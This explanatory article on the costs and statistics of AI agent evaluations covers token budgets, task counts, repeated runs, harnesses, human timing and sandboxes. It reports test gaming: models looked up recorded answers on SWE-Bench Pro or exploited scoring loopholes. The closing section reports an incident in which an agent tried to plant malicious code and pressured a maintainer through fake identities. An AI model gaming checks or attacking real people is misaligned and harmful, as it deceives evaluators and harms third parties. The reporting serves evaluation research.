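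AISI's own rule of thumb is much steeper, rising from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The fitted exponent can't produce jumps that large, so these figures are best treated as rough orders of magnitude. Actual token use on long tasks varies widely. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on software that would take an engineer weeks.

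A limit set from the power law would also be too low for many runs, because the law describes the cheapest success and leaves out failures. The exponent may differ in other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) measured the text GPT-5.4 produced while solving mathematical programming puzzles and found an exponent of 0.64. That analysis covered only puzzles the model solved at least half the time. The few exponents above 1 all came from agents.

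The extreme case is *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and read the documentation. Its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests, some of them hidden. Many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, but one MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

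A large token budget doesn't always lead to a large bill. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251, and failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The models' training data probably included many of the open-source programs they were asked to rebuild, which may inflate their scores. However, agents also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

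For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 MirrorCode tasks three times each, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per run. The seven-day limit would still have stopped the 19-day run. If all 90 runs cost as much as gotree, testing one model would cost about $22,600, and at $2,600 per run it would cost $234,000. When *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, at 56%.

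### The bill for 50 million tokens

At the worked example's prices, and with the same mix of cached input, new input and output, ten times the tokens cost ten times as much. A run of 50 million tokens costs $145, so running 100 tasks once each costs $14,500. Comparing six models at the same prices and token usage would cost $87,000, which is more than many academic grants could cover.

These are maximum costs, and many runs stop before using their whole budget. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, a second model ended a run once the agent had given essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks and about 66% on TerminalBench. With feedback, at most about 13% of runs on any benchmark used their whole budget. If 90 of the 100 runs in the example ended at 5 million tokens and ten continued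 to 50 million, the bill would be $2,755.

Long runs can also cost much less per token. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 352 million tokens per test, which cost $75.83. That is about 22 cents per million tokens, against $2.90 in the worked example. At the lower rate, 50 million tokens would cost about $11. Sonnet 5.5 also scored highest, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

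### When more computing doesn't help

HealthBench scores barely changed beyond 16,000 tokens. In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons with lower effort. If results like these were typical, small teams would lose little by using small budgets.

HAL's result doesn't conflict with AISI's, because an effort setting, unlike a token budget, changes how much the model reasons and how it approaches the task. HAL's result also comes from older models, and for Anthropic's models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

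Newer models on harder tests show much larger gains. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest scores was 10 points on the previous version of the index and 20 on this one.

A model can fail tasks at higher effort that it solves at lower effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each task only once per setting, so some of those changes are due to chance.

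Sun and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro are more worrying for evaluators. The project files contained a record of the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. More computing had given the model more opportunity to find the answer. After they removed the record and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. A score is a lower bound on ability only if the agent got it by doing the task, so a team that raises the budget also needs to check how the agent succeeded.

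Effort can also change behaviour in other ways. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 of the tasks that tested whether an agent would notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's success rate fell from 52% to 27% at high effort, because it concentrated on its own assignment and read less of the shared files. A study of how models behave should therefore use the setting people use in practice, or test several.

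A team that mainly wants to know what a model can do could start every task at the lowest effort and retry only the failures at the highest. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83% to 89% and cut the cost by 17%, but it raised the cost for four of the eight models. It also gives the agent a second attempt at every task it fails, so the score isn't comparable with single-attempt scores.

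### Agent costs and human wages

Agents may also be becoming more expensive relative to the work they do, which would be bad news for small teams. The evidence comes from METR's chart of spending against time horizons, the task lengths at which a model has a 50% chance of success. An hourly rate can be calculated by dividing the budget a model needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. For GPT-5, the rate was about $13 for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, the latter being about what the chart assumes for a human engineer. For o3, it reached $350. These figures rely on estimated token prices, but they suggest that the hourly rate rises steeply as horizons get longer.

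One counterargument is that this calculation overstates the cost of the work. A model's horizon rises partly because it solves a few tasks much longer than that horizon, and the budget has to be large enough to cover them. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. For the leading models of early 2026, successful runs on tasks near their horizon cost about 3% as much as human labour, and that share had not risen as models improved.

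The reply is more convincing about the cost of using agents, although agents tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. The gotree result fits the reply well, since $251 is 2.6% of the $9,600 that two weeks of an engineer's time costs at $120 an hour.

Even if costs stayed at 3% of the cost of human labour, evaluators would pay more as benchmarks moved to longer tasks. With labour at $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 for a one-hour task and $144 for a 40-hour task. Evaluators also pay for failed runs, some of which continue until the token budget runs out.

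### What a small budget can support

If a model solves a task without cheating on a small token budget, that success remains valid when someone later tests the model with a larger budget. A failure shows only that the model, with the scaffold and settings used, didn't solve the task within that budget. A ranking of an older and a newer model also applies only to the budget used, because the newer one may gain more from extra tokens.

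Sometimes a small budget is the right one. A study of what an amateur could do with $20 of model usage doesn't need $145 runs, but researchers do need large budgets to support a claim that a model couldn't help a well-funded hacking group.

Nobody can yet reliably forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods. Some regularities may help, including the power law and the smooth rise of many benchmark curves. But Liu and colleagues found that the point where an agent slowed down on the packing puzzle didn't match the curve for similar problems. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, reports that scores eventually level off for models of every period, but that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so last year's models are a poor guide to how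 many tokens this year's can use.

To check whether its token limit lowered the score, a team that ran 100 tasks at 5 million tokens could choose ten of the failures at random and rerun them with 50 million, for at most $1,450. If three of the ten now succeed, the original score clearly underestimates what the model can do. If none do, the limit probably mattered less, though ten tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

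## How many tasks and repeated runs a sound result needs

If a team reruns ten failed tasks with a larger token budget and the agent fails all ten again, a 95% confidence interval still allows that the agent could solve up to 28% of such tasks with the larger budget. Narrowing that range takes more runs, either on new tasks or on the same ten, and the better choice depends on what the team wants to claim.

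### The error in a single score

People rarely care about the particular 100 bugs in a software benchmark. They want to know how well a model fixes bugs in general, so the 100 are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool and splits the uncertainty into two parts. One comes from the draw, since another 100 tasks might have been easier. The other comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For *N* tasks run *k* times each:

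> Variance of the mean score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks ÷ k) ÷ N

The variance between tasks measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and the variance within tasks measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

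If a team runs each task once and marks it pass or fail, the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task add up to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. At a 50% success rate, that is 0.25. With 100 tasks, the standard error is then 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

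This formula understates the uncertainty on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks and found that with 100 tasks, intervals labelled 95% contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes or fails every task, the formula gives an error of zero, which is unjustified after only 20 tasks. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, each of which takes a few lines of code. For 20 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For ten failures out of ten, it runs from 0% to 28%, which is the source of the figure in the opening example.

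Related tasks also provide less information than their number suggests. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled. An agent benchmark that takes many of its tasks from one piece of software could have the same problem.

### Comparing two models

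Most evaluations compare models, which takes more data because both scores are uncertain. A team has to decide how often it will accept a false alarm, usually 5% of the time, and how often it wants to detect a real gap, usually 80%. The second figure is the test's statistical power. With those two choices, the number of tasks is:

> Tasks needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference ÷ gap²

If two models are tested on different tasks and each succeeds about half the time, the variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 1,570 tasks per model.

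If both models attempt the same tasks, some of the random variation from task selection cancels out, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. When their results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves and 785 tasks are enough. That correlation is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this variance was usually close to p × (1 − p), as a correlation of 0.5 implies. The reduction requires no extra runs, provided the team keeps the result for each task and analyses the differences task by task.

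The costs below use the $14.50 run from the earlier worked example.

| True gap | Tasks per model, if the models take different tasks | Tasks, if both take the same ones | Cost of running both models on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 200 | $5,700 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 | $22,800 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 4,910 | $142,300 |

Few agent benchmarks have enough tasks to detect the smaller gaps. By the same formula, running each task once reliably detects a gap of about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and about 15 points on Terminal-Bench, which has 89. Miller suggested that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. The worked example behind that advice contains an arithmetic error, and the corrected figure is about 730, still more than most agent benchmarks have.

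So a small team can afford to show that one model is much better than another, but showing a slight difference can cost more than many academic grants and often requires more tasks than anyone has built.

### When repeats help

The value of repeating a task depends on how much the results vary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks near its limit, which take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

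Suppose it solves the mixed third half the time. The variance is then 0.167 between tasks and 0.083 within tasks. Running each task eight times divides only the within-task variance by eight, so the total falls from 0.250 to 0.177. On 100 tasks, this reduces the standard error from 5.0 points to 4.2, or by 16%, for eight times the money. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to 4.1 points.

Running 800 different tasks once each would cost the same as the eight repeats and reduce the standard error to 1.8 points. A team could match the standard error of the repeats with 141 tasks, each run once.

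Real data give similar results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three coding models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Based on the spread they report, eight runs per task would cut the standard error by about 12% for an agent that solved 63.5% of the tasks and by about 25% for one that solved 34.4%.

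More generally, if a team can pay for *R* runs in total and runs each task *k* times, the variance of the average accuracy is (*k* × variance between tasks + variance within tasks) ÷ *R*. This never falls as *k* grows, so the best way to estimate average accuracy with a fixed number of runs is to run as many tasks as possible once each.

That assumes more tasks exist. If a benchmark has 89 tasks and each new task would take an engineer a week to build, repeating the existing ones may be the only practical improvement.

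Repeated runs also help more in comparisons between models. Wang found that once two models take the same tasks, run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two models had to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant when Wang treated their scores as independent, and 8 points when Wang compared them problem by problem. Also averaging many answers to each problem lowered the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

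In the 5-point comparison, if both models follow METR's pattern of thirds, eight runs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 785 to about 330 but raise the number of runs per model from 785 to over 2,600. Wang's finding is therefore a good reason to repeat tasks rather than add new ones only when tasks are scarce.

The choice of tasks also explains why published advice on repeats can look inconsistent. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Nine runs of 500 tasks is 4,500 task runs, close to the 4,910 in the table. But nine repeats can show that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, while nearly 5,000 different tasks can show that it is better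 at that kind of work.

Academics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm ran this experiment, which had nearly three times as many runs as HAL. They used models with public weights and got some of their computing from Sweden's national academic infrastructure.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so a team might hope to remove the noise at no extra cost.

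Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change a token, and an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. The agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code in the first run, and to look through the project more widely in the second. It put its fix in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but succeeded in the second.

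Lowering the temperature can also change what a team is measuring. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. For a multiple-choice question that the model answers in a single token, it is better to read the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This takes one request and removes the run-to-run noise completely, but there is no equivalent for an agent's work.

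### Measuring reliability

Claims about consistency require repeated runs. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and one that has a 50% chance on every task both average 50%, and one run per task isn't enough to distinguish them. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would much prefer the first.

The usual measure is pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the estimate for that task is:

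> pass^k = (ways to choose k runs from the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k runs from all n)

With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. An agent that follows METR's pattern of thirds has an average success rate of 50% and a pass^8 of about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of only 0.4%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure in a customer service test. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a company's rules and changes records in a database. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it could evidently handle some tasks nearly every time.

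Later models still have this problem. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changes to the data in real software products, Kimi-K3 solved 74% of tasks on average, 88% at least once in three attempts, and only 59% all three times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

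Measuring reliability well takes many tasks as well as repeated runs. With 115 tasks, a pass^8 of 25% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing of coding agent and model 52 times on a single task. This shows in detail how much the finished software varies, but only for that task.

Repeats can also expose faulty tasks. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times while building the test, and examined those with few or no successes. The benchmark as a whole still had faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks. Error bars don't account for mistakes like these, and adding tasks or runs won't average them out.

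### The $320,000 estimate

HAL cost about $40,000 with one run per task for each combination of model and scaffold. Hugging Face estimates that a statistically credible version would need eight runs per task and cost about $320,000. The multiplication is correct, but $320,000 is a misleading estimate of what rigorous evaluation costs.

If HAL's tasks behave like METR's, spending the extra $280,000 on repeated runs of the same tasks would narrow the error bars on average accuracy by about 16%. Spending it on runs of new tasks would narrow them by 65%, but building those tasks, seven times the original number, would add a large expense.

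Measuring reliability requires repeated runs, but few questions require them on all nine benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks from two benchmarks. Those 14,325 runs would cost about $26,000 at HAL's average price. They needed more runs to test reworded instructions and deliberate faults in the tools, and they had computing credits from OpenAI and Google. Even so, the core of a serious reliability study costs much less than $320,000.

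A team that only wants to know pass^8 can also save money by stopping the runs of a task once the agent fails it, because the agent can no longer succeed on all eight attempts. With METR's pattern of thirds, this takes an average of 3.7 runs per task instead of eight. If every run cost the same, the $320,000 would fall to about $147,000 with no loss of information about pass^8. The evaluation would take longer, because the team has to wait for each result before repeating a task.

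### Choosing fewer, better questions

Teams can also save money by leaving out tasks that say little about a model. Item response theory, which exam designers developed for people, gives a way to find them. In a common version, each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones:

> Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

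Researchers estimate these numbers from the results of models that have already taken the test. For questions with equal discrimination, the information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question is most informative when that chance is 50%, and about a fifth as informative when it is 95%.

The tinyBenchmarks method uses item response theory to choose a small set of questions that represent the whole test, then estimates the full score from a model's answers to them. According to Hugging Face, the method reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

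tinyBenchmarks has a smaller error than the 10 points given earlier for 100 tasks because it uses what earlier models' answers showed about the other 13,900 questions to predict a new model's score on them. The prediction therefore depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones, and it may be wrong if a developer has trained the new model to be unusually good at one subject.

Flash-HELM saves money by first running every model on a small sample, which is enough to separate the strong from the weak. Only the top candidates, whose order is still in doubt, go on to larger samples. In the analysis behind it, 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking as the full HELM. That would reduce a bill of roughly $100,000 to between $500 and $1,000.

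Adaptive testing goes further and chooses each question based on the model's answers so far, as some computerised exams do. It starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and picks the unused question that should be most informative. It stops when the estimate is precise enough. Different models get different questions, so the results are comparable only if the difficulty estimates are right.

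### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simple filter that keeps only the tasks earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. On the agent benchmarks where the filter was usable, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. That makes testing 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper, slightly less than the 2 to 3.5 times that Hugging Face reports from the same work.

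Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks that could be dropped. Those in Ndzomga's study have 45 to 307 tasks, while a question-answering test may have thousands. An agent's result on one task is also a weak predictor of its results on others. On Online Mind2Web, the average correlation between agents' results on different tasks was 0.03, and the highest average for any of the eight benchmarks was 0.30. Each result is also noisy, because most of these agents attempted each task only once. Wang argues that when run-to-run noise is high, no small set of questions can give a reliable signal.

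Changing the scaffold can also make old difficulty estimates wrong. A task that was hard because the old scaffold handled web pages badly may be easy with a new one. Ndzomga tested this by choosing tasks without the data from one scaffold and then predicting the results of agents that used it. With the best selection method, the smaller test still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but predictions of their scores became much worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every agent, accuracy fell to 0.65, from 0.90 when the data included agents with the same scaffolds. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, it fell below zero.

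A ranking is enough for someone choosing between two products, but it doesn't show how much better the winner is or whether any of the models is good enough for the job. For example, learning that a model ranks third is little help to a regulator who wants to know whether it can break into a company's network.

The filter also discards the hardest tasks, where a new ability would first appear, and the easiest, where a surprising failure would show. It becomes outdated as models improve and medium tasks become easy. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it couldn't work because only four of the 65 tasks were in the middle range. Ndzomga recommends the smaller test for routine rankings and the full benchmark for setting up the filter, checking for drift and testing major advances. Safety evaluations will often need the full benchmark because they test major advances.

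### Sharing the records of past runs

The best way to save on a run is to reuse one that somebody has already paid for. Ndzomga's study, for example, needed no new agent runs because it took its results from HAL's own records. The runs in those records had cost $46,000, which Hugging Face misreports as the cost of an independent reproduction by Ndzomga.

Reuse is difficult when every team stores its results differently. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format. It specifies what a record should contain, checks that records are valid and converts logs from popular harnesses, including HELM's. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results to its public repository. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation, and for question-answering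 tests the methods above cut costs by far more than a factor of two. The claim is more plausible for agents, and reuse doesn't require dropping any tasks.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 benchmarks, 11,891 tasks and 745 agents, meaning combinations of model and scaffold. The researchers collected and converted public results for 24 of the benchmarks themselves, and spent about $10,000 running five models on the other six. They used the data to rank the models by general ability, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with one from Epoch AI.

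The corpus has 923,158 records but fewer runs, because some records are the results of separate checks within a run. SWE-bench Verified has results from 192 agents, while ten of the benchmarks have results from only five.

Researchers who save the result of each check can change the scoring rule without rerunning the evaluation. Krsteski and colleagues found that if a task counts as solved only when every check passes, scores can be close to zero even though the agent passed many of the checks. Their legal tasks have about 60 checks each, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would complete fewer than 5% of the tasks. A single published score would not show how many checks the agent passed, and repeating the evaluation to find out would be expensive.

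Old records can't show what a new model does, and they are hard to interpret if they leave out the token budget or the scaffold's settings. Detailed logs may also reveal answers that later end up in training data. Old records are still very useful for planning, because a team can estimate the variance between and within tasks from other people's runs, put both numbers into the formula, and find out before spending anything whether it can afford enough runs to detect the gap it is looking for.

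## Engineering work, test environments and human comparisons

A budget for evaluation runs leaves out the staff time needed to get them to work. According to METR, the runs needed to measure one new model on its software tasks take about a day in theory, but the whole job takes at least one to two weeks in practice, even though METR is a specialist organisation that has already built the tasks.

### From a new model to a published score

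METR's staff start by connecting to the model and finding out how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they also have to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar API behaviour. For an open-weight model, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and doesn't log requests, because METR's private tasks have to stay out of training data.

Next they try the model on a small set of development tasks. They choose a scaffold, which may be a simple loop or a commercial product such as Claude Code, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a command format it keeps getting wrong. They keep these tasks separate from the test tasks, because if they tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the score would partly measure the tuning.

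Staff then launch six runs of every task, about 1,000 in total. They often have to restart runs because servers break and some tasks turn out to be faulty. Without restarts, a crashed server would count as a failure by the model. But staff can restart a run only because of a fault in the server or task, not because the model failed.

When the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring code. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. Such checks are routinely needed. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

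METR doesn't have the capacity to measure the time horizon of every important model. Its list of recent models without a published time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

### What HAL built and what its logs showed

Before HAL, setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more. The HAL harness, which Kapoor and colleagues built and whose code is free to use, cut the running time from weeks to hours by renting hundreds of virtual machines at once and giving each task its own. It copies in the files, enforces the time limit, collects the logs and then deletes the machine to stop the charges.

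Much of the engineering went into problems that have little to do with AI research. A widely used library recognised reasoning models by checking for the names of OpenAI's o-series, so it didn't support GPT-5's reasoning settings until someone updated it. A bug in the logging software took months to fix, even though the team could talk directly to its engineers. Developers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and an agent that hit the limit and didn't retry would fail silently and score zero. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest customer tier, so larger evaluations needed special approval.

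Kapoor and colleagues also had GPT-5 read 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and flag problems, including environment barriers and tool failures. An environment barrier is something outside the agent's control, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a software package it can't install. A tool failure is an error in using the tools provided.

| Benchmark | Barrier in failed runs | Barrier in successful runs | Tool failure in failed runs | Tool failure in successful runs |
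|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (finding information online) | 56% | 2% | 32% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research results) | 40% | 11% | 90% | 84% |

For AssistantBench and SciCode, "successful" includes partly correct work.

Tool failures were almost universal on SciCode and CORE-Bench, but they barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones, because agents often recovered. Environment barriers are more worrying, since they can make a model look less capable than it is. The table doesn't show that 40% or more of the failures would have succeeded in a working environment. An agent that gets past a missing file may fail at the next step, and the only way to find out is to fix the fault and replay the run from that point, which the team couldn't afford. The AssistantBench figures also exaggerate the contrast,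 because the definition used there counted only runs that ended without a final answer.

Human reviewers checked samples of 31 to 49 runs that GPT-5 had flagged on three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They didn't measure how many problems GPT-5 had missed, which would have required reading long transcripts it hadn't flagged.

The log analysis also caught a data leak that the final scores would not have revealed. For the airline tasks in τ-bench, the team had used the official scaffold, which shows the model some worked examples before it starts. Some of those examples came from the test itself. The team found this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and discarded the results.

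### What shared software provides

A small team no longer has to write its own harness. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, tools, isolated environments and grading, and lets researchers review what an agent did. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents, a program for searching transcripts, and another that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough.

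METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 and later replaced it with Inspect, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. To check whether this changed its results, METR ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and o3's time horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria compared with 78 under Inspect. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, suited those two models slightly better. The differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, but METR had to repeat a lot of work to learn that.

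In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues noted that Inspect didn't compare costs and had only limited support for analysing logs and for spreading work over many machines. AISI's newer tools cover some of this. People still have to decide whether a task is fair, whether a strange success was cheating, and whether an agent should have internet access, because no shared tool can do this for them. In METR's account, these decisions take up much of the staff time.

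### Writing tasks and keeping them working

An agent task needs instructions, starting files, a working environment and code that scores the result. Someone who didn't write the task then has to attempt it, because the writer already knows what the instructions are supposed to mean. In November 2024, AISI wrote that building its test suites had taken thousands of hours.

The work continues after publication. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 using 170 tasks. By January 2026 it had removed 15 of them and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. That is about a third of the original suite in ten months. METR also added 73 tasks, which brought the total to 228. (Six runs of all 228 would be 1,368, so the figure of about 1,000 fits the older suite better.)

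These repairs and additions changed the results. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. Some of this is noise between runs. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, so progress looked faster. METR thinks the new suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. A team can't make corrections like these if it stops working on a benchmark after publishing it.

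### Timing skilled people

A time horizon is meaningful only if someone has measured how long the tasks take people. Successful human attempts also show that a task is possible, which matters when every model fails it. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then averages the times of those who succeed, so failed attempts add to the cost without providing a time.

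Rein and colleagues (2025) gathered 563 human attempts, totalling more than 1,500 hours, for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. RE-Bench used 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, or 568 hours. At the $120 an hour used earlier for an engineer's time, these attempts would cost about $180,000 for HCAST and $68,000 for RE-Bench. Either amount is more than HAL spent on all its model usage.

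Longer tasks make this much worse. METR's revised suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The rest are estimates, which can be very rough. Epoch AI's estimate for rebuilding gotree, for example, ranged from 2 to 17 weeks. The suite also has too few tasks hard enough for the best models to fail, so when METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

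Before the notice, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, less than a month after its release. If METR timed three people on each of 50 new 40-hour tasks, the work would take 6,000 hours and cost $720,000 at the same rate, excluding the cost of writing the tasks and running models. METR would also need skilled people to make 150 attempts, each lasting a full working week. Human timing is one of the few parts of evaluation research where labour alone requires close to lab-scale resources.

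Researchers may be able to estimate difficulty more cheaply. A commenter in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests calibrating AI models to judge how long a task would take a person, or using data from people's ordinary work. Researchers would still need some human times to check either method. Many studies don't need human times at all. For example, a researcher who wants to know which of two agents fixes more bugs, or whether an agent follows a company's refund policy, needs tasks and a scoring rule.

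### Keeping the agent contained

An agent that can run commands can do damage, so evaluators confine it to a sandbox, an environment cut off from their other systems. In July 2026, AISI had an incident involving a sandbox with an open internet connection while it was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. The *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters so that it could see the models' full ability. Both practices were standard in AISI's hacking tests.

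In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 43 runs used Mythos 5, including nine of the ten.

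The agents used a connection that AISI had allowed, so they didn't break out of the sandbox. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody was watching the runs live. A general security alert about unusual network traffic exposed the problem on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped everything within an hour.

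Better instructions to the model would not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. In its October report on the incident, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

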